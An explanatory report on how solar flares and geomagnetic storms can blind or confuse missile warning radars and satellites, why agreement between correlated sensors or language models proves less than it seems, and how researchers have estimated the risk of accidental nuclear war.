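| X-rays | 8 minutes | Shortwave radio on the daylight side | Lost links | Only the odds of a flare |
| Energetic particles | 20 minutes to a few hours | Satellite detectors and electronics, polar radio | Specks in images, computer faults, lost links | Short notice after a flare |
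| Magnetised gas cloud | 15 hours to 4 days | Radar and GPS signals, satellite orbits | Wrong positions, clutter, lost tracks | Arrival fairly well, strength poorly |

### Radio bursts and receiver noise

A radar detects an object by picking a faint echo out of the noise in its receiver. The Sun always adds a little to that noise, but its radio emission becomes thousands of times stronger during some flares, which are sudden releases of magnetic energy. Astronomers measure this emission in solar flux units, each equal to 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz. The quiet Sun produces about 75 units near 1,000 MHz.

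On 4 November 2015, air traffic radars in Sweden, Belgium and Norway displayed nonexistent aircraft in straight lines pointing towards the Sun. The problem began at several Swedish stations at once, and some became overloaded and lost real aircraft. The authorities partly closed the airspace over southern Sweden. Marqué, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation*, matched the two periods of false echoes to two peaks in a solar radio burst that reached about 157,000 solar flux units.

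Nobody could have predicted that burst from the flare itself, which was ordinary. The Sun produces about 31 flares at least that strong in an average year. The burst came about half an hour after the flare's X-rays had peaked, and most of its power lay in a narrow band around 1,000 MHz. At 1,415 MHz, one of the frequencies the US Air Force monitors, the peak was only 5,800 units. Marqué and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a way to forecast such bursts. Better monitoring could at least identify one as it happens.

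The radars in that incident detect coded replies from equipment on aircraft, so they are an imperfect guide to missile warning radars, which detect reflections. An Air Force history that Knipp and colleagues quote provides more direct evidence. It records that on 15 July 2002, after a large flare with several radio bursts, a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that the radar had reported several incoming objects that were not there. The entry does not name the radar or describe how officers reacted.

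Whether noise causes blindness or false echoes depends on how the receiver handles it. A receiver reports an echo when the incoming power exceeds a threshold. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that ordinary random noise crosses it once in a million tries. If the noise rises eightfold and the threshold stays the same, noise will cross it almost once in five tries. Radars commonly raise the threshold as noise increases, which limits false echoes but makes the radar miss weak real ones. The adjustment may also lag behind a flickering burst like the one in 2015, whose pulses were probably shorter than a quarter of a second.

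Marqué and colleagues estimate from a 40-year survey that bursts above 100,000 units between 1,000 and 1,700 MHz occur about every eight months near the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle. A particular air traffic radar is vulnerable mainly when the Sun is near the horizon, so it would be exposed to such a burst about every four years near the peak. The interval could be shorter for a warning radar in the far north, where the summer Sun stays low in the sky all day. In midwinter the same radar may be in darkness and have no exposure.

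### How much range a radar could lose

To estimate the interference, Marqué and colleagues multiplied the burst's strength by the antenna's effective area and the receiver's bandwidth. They found that an air traffic radar pointing at the Sun would have received about 2,500 times the power at which interference starts to matter.

A similar calculation works for a larger radar pointing away from the Sun. Suppose its antenna has an effective area of 100 square metres and the burst is 10,000 units, or 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre per hertz. Every antenna picks up some signal from directions outside its main beam, called sidelobes. If the Sun is in a sidelobe 30 decibels below the main beam, the antenna is a thousand times less sensitive in that direction, so its effective area there is 0.1 square metres. An antenna that receives one polarisation collects half the power of an unpolarised burst.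 The receiver's normal noise, expressed as a temperature, is 500 kelvin.

- Solar noise received: ½ × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per hertz
- Solar noise as a temperature, after dividing by Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³): about 3,600 kelvin
- Total noise compared with normal: (500 + 3,600) ÷ 500, or about 8.2 times
- Detection range compared with normal: 1 ÷ 8.2^(1/4), or about 59 per cent

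The last step uses a fourth root because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the object. The pulse spreads out on its way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back.

If the radar could normally detect a given warhead at 4,000 kilometres, it would now detect it at about 2,360. Travelling at seven kilometres a second, the warhead would cover the difference in nearly four minutes, about half of the roughly eight minutes available for assessment and decision. The loss would be smaller if the horizon already limited the radar's range more than noise did.

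The effect depends heavily on how strong the Sun's radio emission is and where the Sun is relative to the beam. A quiet Sun in the same sidelobe adds only about five per cent to the noise. If the main beam points at the 10,000-unit burst, the range in that direction falls to about 11 per cent of normal. A burst of 373,000 units, the highest figure from May 1967, would cut the range to about a quarter of normal even through the sidelobe.

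GPS receivers are vulnerable too, because the satellite signals they receive are very weak. *The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) reports that a radio burst of more than a million solar flux units in December 2006 left some civilian receivers on the daylight side of the Earth tracking fewer than the four satellites they need to calculate a position, so their positions were poor or unavailable for tens of minutes. Communications networks often use GPS for timing, so a long outage could affect them too.

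### Lost radio links and specks in the detectors

A flare's X-rays knock electrons off atoms in the lower ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. The lower ionosphere then absorbs much of the shortwave radio passing through it to the higher layers, which reflect the signals beyond the horizon. This happens only on the daylight side of the Earth. The main effect is the loss of shortwave radio links, because warning radars use much higher frequencies that lose far less power in the lower ionosphere, and the X-rays have little effect on infrared sensors. Forecasters can judge from sunspots whether a large flare is likely, but they cannot predict when it will happen.

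Energetic particles, mostly protons, extend the radio blackout to the polar regions, where the Earth's magnetic field lets them in. They can also damage satellites and interfere with their instruments. On 19 January 2026, forecasters announced the first radiation storm since October 2003 to reach "severe", the fourth of five levels. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *S4 (Severe) Solar Radiation Storm in Progress* (2026) warned of greater risk to satellites, especially in geostationary orbit, and of the loss of long-distance shortwave radio near the poles.

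Space.com's *Earth was just hit by the strongest solar radiation storm* describes the protons as a "snowstorm" of white specks in images from SOHO, a spacecraft that watches the Sun. A particle that strikes a detector can leave a bright spot much as light does. An infrared warning satellite can make the same kind of error, but a speck normally lasts for one image, while a missile plume burns for minutes and moves along a plausible path. Software that requires a source to persist over many images should therefore reject nearly all the specks. In a severe storm, the specks could still hide a faint plume or lead operators to accept only the brightest sources.

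The Earth's magnetic field usually gives geostationary satellites some protection. During the storm of May 2024, the solar wind pushed the field's outer boundary inside their orbit, according to *Effects of the May 2024 Solar Storm on the Earth's Radiation Belts* (2026). In May 1967 the only geostationary satellite that measured this effect spent more than three hours outside the boundary. American infrared warning satellites orbit at about this height or rise above it for part of each orbit.

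The atmosphere shields computers on the ground, though imperfectly. A flare on 11 November 2025 caused the largest rise in radiation at ground level in almost 20 years, as Lee (2026) reports in *Last Year’s Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost*. Researchers used the event to collect data on its effects on electronics in aircraft and on the ground.

Not every flare produces many particles, but the first can arrive 20 minutes after a flare, which leaves little time to prepare. The radiation may then keep rising, because the shock wave ahead of the gas cloud accelerates more particles on its way to Earth. BKG, Germany's federal mapping agency, thinks the flare and the shock wave both contributed to the radiation in January 2026.

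### Geomagnetic storms and wrong positions

The gas cloud, called a coronal mass ejection, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field when it arrives. The disturbance drives electric currents through the upper atmosphere, heats it and makes the ionosphere uneven. Radio signals that cross the ionosphere slow down, bend and flicker. The rapid flickering is called scintillation.

GPS receivers provide the best public measurements because thousands of them operate continuously. In *Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, Younas (2025) found errors of up to 70 metres in the central United States during the May 2024 storm, even with a positioning method that is normally very precise. In November 2025, errors exceeded ten metres in some places. In *GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet*, Starr (2026) describes strong scintillation across the country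 from about 80 to 120 degrees west, which scientists had never seen over such a wide area at these latitudes. Younas, Nishimura and colleagues, in *Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and its Impact on Navigation*, call such disturbances a recurring feature of several storms in the current solar cycle.

These errors do not translate directly into radar errors, but the same electrons delay radar signals too. The delay falls with the square of the frequency, so it is about 13 times larger for a warning radar at 440 MHz than for the main civilian GPS signal. A heavily charged ionosphere can add around 200 metres to the radar's measured distance, and more if the beam crosses it at a shallow angle. An error of that size would hardly matter in deciding whether missiles are coming. Rapid changes in the error are a bigger problem, because predictions of where an object will land depend on small changes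 in its measured position.

Storms can also produce radar echoes where there is no solid object, because the aurora reflects radar signals. Knipp and colleagues mention that auroral interference affected some NORAD radars in the 1960s. Satellite crews also have to screen out the aurora, which makes it one of the few natural sources of unwanted signals in both kinds of sensor. However, it should not produce signals that look like a rocket plume and a matching ballistic track.

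Satellites in low orbits face a different problem. Heating makes the upper atmosphere expand, and the extra drag slows them down. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, followed a Russian satellite that normally lost 38 metres of altitude a day but lost 180 metres a day during the storm. They used a simple model that estimated the density at 400 kilometres at up to six times its earlier level, while *CosmicDancePro* (2026), a study of satellites in low orbits, gives a peak of 20 times the baseline. The infrared warning satellites orbit far too high for this to affect them.

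Solar storms matter for the radars because operators need a catalogue of known objects to tell an old satellite from a new missile. Predicted positions can be wrong by several kilometres within a day of a storm, and NORAD lost track of many satellites for several days during the storms of 1989 and 2003. After a storm in May 2024, thousands of satellites, most of them in SpaceX's Starlink network, began correcting their orbits automatically. Parker and Linares estimate that nearly half of all active satellites manoeuvred at once. They were concerned with collisions, but radar operators watching for missiles also have to identify any object that is not where the catalogue places it.

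Forecasters have time to track a gas cloud after it leaves the Sun, and their estimate of its arrival time can be good. The strength of the storm it will cause at Earth is harder to predict, because it depends heavily on the direction of the cloud's magnetic field. Monitoring spacecraft measure that direction about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and a cloud moving at 1,000 kilometres a second covers that distance in 25 minutes. In May 2024, even forecasts issued the day before were badly wrong. On an index where the storm reached 400, they were 100 to 300 points too low at its onset and far too high after most of it had passed.

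In January 2026 there was earlier evidence, partly by luck. The Solar Orbiter spacecraft was close to the line between the Sun and the Earth, and the cloud passed it seven hours before reaching Earth (Sahade, Mac Cormack and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the 'Martin Luther King' Event*).

### May 1967: solar noise that looked like jamming

The best-documented case of the Sun disrupting missile warning radars began on 23 May 1967. A large group of sunspots produced three flares in less than two hours. Observers measured a radio burst of 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz, the strongest recorded until then.

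The American early warning system then relied on three radar sites in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire, all operating at 440 MHz. Nobody was measuring the Sun at that frequency, but Knipp and colleagues consider an extremely strong burst at 440 MHz "virtually certain". Measurements below and above that frequency support their view, since one instrument at 184 MHz went off its scale and the record measurement was made at 606 MHz. The Sun was low above the horizon at all three sites, and the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it. Some antennas pointed directly at the Sun, and others could receive its noise through their sidelobes.

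The three radars therefore failed together, although they were thousands of kilometres apart. This looked like Soviet jamming to officers who did not know about the flare, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war. Strategic Air Command prepared aircraft for take-off.

NORAD had solar forecasters on hand, which was unusual at the time. The Air Force had opened a solar forecasting centre in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, then moved it into NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex and staffed it around the clock. Arnold Snyder, a forecaster on duty that day, recalled in AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) that the command post asked about solar activity. He replied, "Yes, half the sun has blown away", and then gave the details more calmly. NORAD also learned that all three sites were in sunlight, and the interference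 faded as the radio burst did. The forecasters persuaded senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause, and the aircraft stayed on the ground.

X-rays had already blocked shortwave links on Earth's daylight side, and the Arecibo research radar in Puerto Rico, which used almost the same frequency as the warning radars, could not observe during the third flare. The eruption had further effects over the next week. Particles began to disrupt polar radio that night. A geomagnetic storm, one of the largest on record, arrived after about 40 hours, within the 36 to 48 hours the forecasters had predicted. The highest point of an Air Force satellite's orbit fell from 403 to 296 kilometres in four days, and Snyder recalled that NORAD had difficulty tracking satellites.

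How close this came to war is much less certain than the physics. The main written evidence is a 1995 presentation based on unclassified Air Force documents from the early 1980s. It describes "drastic impacts" on NORAD's warning systems and a "near incident". It also says that outside agencies, unaware of the solar activity, "made uninformed decisions" bearing on choices at the highest levels of government. The passage that Knipp and colleagues reproduce does not mention bombers or jamming.

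Those details depend mostly on memory. Authors who were present in 1967 or worked on the later analysis say that the radio bursts caused many of the effects. The statement that the forecasters' information allowed aircraft engines to cool comes from online tributes to their commander, Colonel C. K. Anderson, after his death in 2015. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that no detailed accounts exist of what happened at each bomber base, though some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway. Another participant told National Geographic that he and his colleagues identified the natural cause after about ten minutes, so the most dangerous period was short if he was right.

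The press release went further than this evidence allows, claiming that the United States "avoided a potential nuclear weapon exchange" and suggesting that the information might have reached President Johnson. Nobody has produced an order to attack, or a record of anyone recommending one. Some of the witnesses were also describing their own service's success, which is a reason to want documents from the bomber command. Knipp and colleagues make a narrower, more convincing argument. If the bombers had taken off, the Soviet Union might have seen this as a provocation, and the disturbed radio links would have made it difficult to call the bombers back.

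The correct explanation was available inside NORAD while other organisations were still acting without it, much as happened with Norway's launch notice in 1995.

### What modern designs can and cannot prevent

In 2015, software at the Belgian control centre filtered out the false aircraft and traffic continued normally, while Norwegian controllers found that their older radars were affected more than the newer ones. Modern missile warning radars combine signals from thousands of small antenna elements, which lets designers suppress reception from a chosen direction. This works well against a solar burst in a sidelobe, but much less well when the Sun is in the main beam, because it would suppress the missile's echo too.

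GPS receivers that use two frequencies can measure and remove most of the ionosphere's delay, but they cannot recover a signal lost to scintillation or a radio burst. Satellite builders use radiation-resistant chips and error-correcting memory. The ionosphere disrupts newer military satellite links at very high frequencies less than it disrupts shortwave radio, and buried cables avoid it altogether. Public sources do not show how well particular warning sensors worked during the storms of 2024 to 2026. No government has reported a false missile alarm from any of those storms, which is mildly reassuring, although a government might keep such an alarm secret.

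These storms are also too common for a warning system to stop working during each one. The American forecasting scale lists an expected frequency of about 200 "strong" geomagnetic storms and four "extreme" ones per solar cycle. News Room America's *NOAA: Strong Geomagnetic Storm Hit Earth* (2026) reports a strong storm on 10 October 2026.

Infrared satellites and radars remain partly independent even when the Sun disturbs both. Solar radio noise can blind a radar, but infrared detectors do not register it as heat. Solar particles can put specks in a satellite's images but do not create radar echoes. Sunlight can cause false detections in an infrared sensor even without a solar flare, as it did in 1983. Solar radio bursts do not reach radars on Earth's night side. No known mechanism would allow the Sun alone to create a convincing false attack, which would require an apparent moving heat source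 followed by a radar track that started in the right place and followed a ballistic path at the right time.

Losing both sensors, or most of the value of each, is much more plausible. On 19 January 2026 forecasters announced the severe radiation storm at 18:54 Universal Time, while it was still intensifying. The gas cloud arrived about six minutes later, so particles were striking satellites and disrupting polar radio while the ionosphere was also becoming disturbed. *Continued activity of the 25th cycle* (2026) records about 15 hours of severe geomagnetic activity over the following days. The Air Force's history of March 1989 lists degraded radar performance, crippled shortwave radio, satellite communications problems and difficulty tracking satellites, all within the same two weeks.

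In such conditions a false report from one sensor could go uncorrected for longer than usual, because the other sensor might be unable to show that it is wrong. A radar with 59 per cent of its normal range searches much less of the sky than its operators may assume. Software that records "no missiles" when this radar detects nothing would treat a loss of sensitivity as evidence of safety, and could miss a real attack.

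## Why can agreement between sensors prove so little?

When an infrared satellite and a radar both report an attack, how strongly to believe them depends on how rarely both would be wrong at once. If their errors are unrelated, this should almost never happen. If a single fault can produce both false reports, it may happen nearly as often as that fault occurs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much the difference matters. The numbers in the sensor example below are illustrative because no government publishes the real ones.

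### Two alarms with unrelated errors

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability an analyst gives to an attack before considering the new sensor data. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable those data are if there is an attack than if there is none. Multiplying the two gives the revised odds:

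revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is one in a million. Each sensor has a 0.99 probability of detecting a real attack and a 0.001 probability of raising a false alarm when there is none.

- One alarm: the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, and the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent.
- Two alarms with independent errors: the ratio is 990 × 990 = 980,100, and the chance is about 49 per cent.

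A single alarm from this very good sensor is almost certainly false, because real attacks are much rarer than sensor errors. A second independent alarm raises the chance of a real attack to roughly even, and a third would raise it to 99.9 per cent. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, and the arithmetic is correct as long as the sensors' errors are independent.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants use a simple model for backup equipment that fails together. They estimate a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. The model assumes that each failure affects either one component or all of them. More elaborate versions allow for a cause that disables only some, such as two pumps out of four.

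Suppose the beta factor for false alarms is 0.1, so a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause. The chance that both sensors raise a false alarm is then the chance of a false alarm from the shared cause plus the chance that two independent false alarms coincide.

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Two separate errors that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081
- Total: about 0.000101
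- Likelihood ratio: 0.99² ÷ 0.000101, or about 9,700
- Chance of an attack: about 1 per cent

Each sensor is as accurate as before, but the chance that two alarms mean an attack has dropped from 49 per cent to 1 per cent. The shared cause now accounts for more than 99 per cent of double false alarms, and coincidence for the rest.

Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause hardly changes the result. Three sensors are far less likely to give false alarms by coincidence, but coincidence was already a negligible part of the total. The shared cause still produces three false alarms with a probability of 0.0001, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000, however many such sensors a country builds.

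| Beta factor | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Chance of attack, prior of one in a million | Chance of attack, prior of one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 980,000 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 89,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9,700 | 1% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 1 (all shared) | 980 | 0.1% | 9% |

Better sensors do not necessarily help either. Suppose engineers eliminate every false alarm that affects one sensor alone, cutting each sensor's false alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. Tests would show a tenfold improvement. But all the remaining false alarms come from the shared cause, so the chance of an attack when both sensors raise an alarm is still one per cent.

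The model is crude and in one respect too pessimistic. It counts any two false alarms as agreement, but NORAD's staff would also check whether the satellite and the radar reported the same launch point and a consistent path. False alarms caused by a solar storm are very unlikely to pass that check, but those from a realistic test scenario like the one of November 1979 could pass easily if the scenario reached both data streams. The beta factor therefore depends on the kind of failure, and a single figure for "sensor dependence" would hide the difference.

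Nobody has published a beta factor for missile warning sensors, and measuring one would be difficult. In the example, both sensors would raise a false alarm together about once in 9,900 opportunities if the beta factor were 0.1, and about once in 91,000 if it were 0.01. Distinguishing these rates takes a very long record of normal operation, and even that would be little help in predicting a fault that has not happened yet. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, similarly argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Software that combines warning data will have to use a guessed beta factor, and so work with a range of answers, here from 0.2 to 8 per cent.

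### What a crisis does to the same two alarms

The last column of the table uses a prior of one in ten thousand, as an analyst might during a serious crisis. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance of an attack is back to 49 per cent. The sensor reports are the same as before, so the whole increase comes from the higher prior, which is a judgement about politics.

This makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If software has already used intelligence about the crisis to reach 49 per cent, and an officer then raises the figure because of the same crisis, the officer ends up at about 99 per cent. The Pentagon's planned synthesis engine would take in intelligence reports alongside sensor data, so its users could make this mistake unless they can see what evidence the score already includes.

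*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of a cruder version of the problem in NORAD's Cold War practice. According to Blair, NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. A tense crisis and one false alarm could therefore have been enough for high confidence, although in the example a crisis prior and one alarm give only a nine per cent chance of attack.

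### When every sensor is silent

A shared failure can also make every sensor miss a real attack. In the example, each sensor misses one attack in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one attack in 10,000, so silence from both cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about 10,000. With a beta factor of 0.1 for misses, the factor is only about 920.

This hardly matters in peacetime, because the chance of an attack is tiny to begin with, but it matters when there is other evidence of one. Suppose intelligence leads analysts to put the chance that an attack is under way at one in ten, and both sensors report nothing. Software that assumes independent misses would lower that chance to about one in 90,000. But if a solar storm is in progress and there is a 50 per cent chance that it has blinded both sensors, their silence only halves the odds, and the chance of an attack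 is still about one in 19. If the storm has certainly blinded both, their silence is no evidence and the chance stays at one in ten. The software can make this correction only if it has information that the sensors might be blind.

Losing a sensor's data is different from receiving a report of no missiles, and in a crisis NORAD's staff might have taken the loss as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues summarise Blair as saying that NORAD worried enough about sabotage and jamming to interpret an unexplained outage this way. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a crisis and one dead radar could then have produced a high-confidence assessment even though no sensor had detected a missile. This reasoning has the same weakness as SAC's in 1961, because a storm or a broken relay station can also cut off a radar.

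### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

One apparent remedy is N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, all the versions analyse the data at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the majority should almost always be right.

The best-known test of this idea dates from 1986 and involves missile defence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threatening object and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students worked separately, with instructions not to discuss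 the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, given how often each program failed. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

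Distance between the teams did little to prevent shared failures. One California program failed 97 tests, and one Virginia program failed 94 of the same tests. About half of all the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these faults arose when programmers had to check whether three radar echoes lay in a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points and checked for 180 degrees, but forgot that zero degrees also means a straight line. The specification was not at fault. Programmers who had never met made the same mistake because that part of the problem was easy to get wrong.

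Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the result might not apply to other problems. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that several versions are useless.

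Knight and Leveson also describe systems that use a second program more cautiously. If their two programs disagree, the Airbus A310's flap controls disconnect and a Swedish railway system turns its signals red. Both systems treat disagreement as a warning and do not need to treat agreement as proof. The approach is harder to copy in missile warning, where no default response is safe whether or not the attack is real.

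Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the subject is topical again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. Whether those versions make different mistakes depends on how much the models that write them differ.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Tests suggest that language models often make the same mistakes, so a group of them is less diverse than its size implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer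 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a military buyer, who would naturally choose the most accurate models available and might assume that models from different suppliers make independent mistakes.

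A supplier's name is a poor guide to whether two models will make different mistakes. In the study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. They also found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An AI that checks an AI warning system could have the same weakness.

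Forecasting, which is closer to assessing an adversary's intentions, shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The result held after questions whose answers the models might have seen in training were removed. Under a standard formula for averaging the correlated errors of n forecasters, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

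Voting can be less accurate than relying on the best single source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but that answer could lose the vote because the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other.

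None of these tests used missile data, and GPT-4o is well behind current models. The software that filters radar tracks may not be a language model. But machine learning for missile warning could plausibly have the same problem, because no country has recordings of a real large-scale nuclear attack. Developers must therefore train their models largely on simulations and test launches. If several companies use the same simulations, their models may all learn the same errors about what an attack looks like.

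Even models with unrelated weaknesses would receive the same input. In June 1980 the faulty chip changed the numbers before they reached the command posts. Ten different models reading the message that showed 2,020 missiles might all have interpreted it correctly and reported an attack. In the earlier example, if the input is false with a probability of 0.0001, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000, however many models are used. Additional models can catch errors in each other's analysis, but only another source of data, such as the direct lines from the sensors, can expose a false input.

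### Estimates of the risk of accidental war

Several researchers have estimated how often false alarms might lead to nuclear war, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about independence. The clearest example is Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences over false alarms in six years, including those of 1979 and 1980, and so assumed a rate of one a year. If the president were willing to launch on a single unconfirmed alarm, an accidental war could come after about a year.

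If the president waited for a second type of sensor to confirm the first, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for launching a counterstrike. For land-based missiles, the second alarm so had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that the alarms were independent and arrived at random, divided 27 minutes by the number of minutes in a year, and got a probability of 0.000051. The expected wait for such an overlap was therefore at least 19,467 years for land-based missiles and about 58,400 years for submarine-launched missiles.

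Marsh called the estimate of one double false alarm in 19,467 years a worst case, but it is one only if radar and infrared false alarms have no common cause. If one alarm in ten affected both types of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once in ten years. Ten years is probably too short, because Marsh also required the two sensors to agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land. But the data cannot support anything like 19,467 years, which would require the share of alarms affecting both types to be well below one in 19,000. None of the six alarms affected both, and by the usual 95 per cent standard, that rules out only a share above about 39 per cent.

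Other researchers in the period modeled different policies. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, calculated the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond to a real attack under four launch policies. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if a country adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. That estimate differs from Marsh's 19,467 years largely because Marsh expected protection from a second, independent sensor.

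The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues is more careful. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. It multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the probability that officials pass an alarm up to the president and the probability that the president then launches. The median estimate is a 0.9 per cent chance per year of a mistaken American or Russian launch, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

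This model also treats false alarms as independent random events, and its uncertain inputs as uncorrelated unless stated otherwise. The assumption matters less here than in Marsh's thesis, because Barrett and colleagues start from the number of serious alarms that actually occurred and do not have to work out how often two sensors would fail together. The model is weaker in how it links alarms to crises. In the model, a launch is more likely if an alarm happens to come during a crisis, but the crisis itself cannot cause alarms. A real crisis might bring more missile tests, exercises and jamming, and each of these can produce a false alarm just when leaders are most ready to believe it.

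There is almost no data on the last step, the president's decision. In the supplement to their article, Barrett and colleagues base the peacetime probability of a launch on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not respond. From that case, their formula gives a distribution with an average of one in three. For a crisis, they found no applicable case and treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which averages one in two.

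Later work covers more routes to war. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) sets out 14 interrelated scenarios, some of which begin with false alarms. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayes' rule to estimate a probability of more than 50 per cent for nuclear war over the previous 66 years, counting crises, accidents and conventional wars together. Spread evenly, that is slightly over one per cent a year. Martin Hellman also arrived at about one per cent a year from all causes. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he warns that methods developed for power plants and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

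Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's similar estimate as a rough check on their own, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the two estimates share part of their data. Barrett's team took their crisis rate from Hellman's work and their alarm rates from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues.

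## How can a natural failure be told from an attack on the sensors?

The loss of several warning sensors at once could be the start of an attack, since a country planning a missile strike has reason to blind its opponent first. It could also come from a storm, a broken relay or a technician's mistake, and in peacetime these causes are far more common. General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, said in late 2015 that interference had blocked data from American satellites 261 times that year. He guessed that an adversary had caused none of them. According to Breaking Defense's *US Jammed Own Satellites 261 Times; What If Enemy Did?* (2015), the cause was "almost always self-jamming", in which American radars and radios accidentally drown out signals from American satellites. Even if three of the cases had been hostile, about 99 per cent would have been accidents.

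Peacetime figures are a poor guide during a war. In March 2026, when Iran was firing missiles and drones at American bases in the Gulf, an officer who lost contact with a radar there would have been right to suspect a strike first. Officers therefore need physical evidence that does not depend on how hostile they think the other side is. Such evidence can be hard to get. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that deliberate jamming can be hard to tell from accidental interference, and Hyten admitted that the military did not know enough about what its own transmitters were doing.

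### Evidence from the Swedish radar failure of 2015

The false aircraft on Swedish air traffic radars on 4 November 2015 make a good test case because people suspected both a solar storm and an attack. Sweden's aviation authority blamed the storm the same day. Five months later, a Norwegian website, relying on one unnamed NATO source, reported that Sweden had privately warned NATO of a cyberattack by hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. The authority's technical director replied that investigators had considered a cyberattack early on but found nothing in the radar data or internet logs to support it (The Register, *Swedish air controllers debunk cyber attack disruption theory*, 2016).

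The timing is the strongest evidence that the Sun was the cause. Marqué and colleagues found that a Belgian radar displayed false aircraft from 14:19 to 14:34 and again from 14:46 to 14:49, Universal Time. The Sun's radio emission near 1,000 MHz was exceptionally strong from about 14:15 to 14:30 and from 14:45 to 15:00. Swedish radars had trouble at almost the same times as the Belgian one. An attacker would have had to start and stop interfering twice, at close to the same times as the solar emission, in more than one country.

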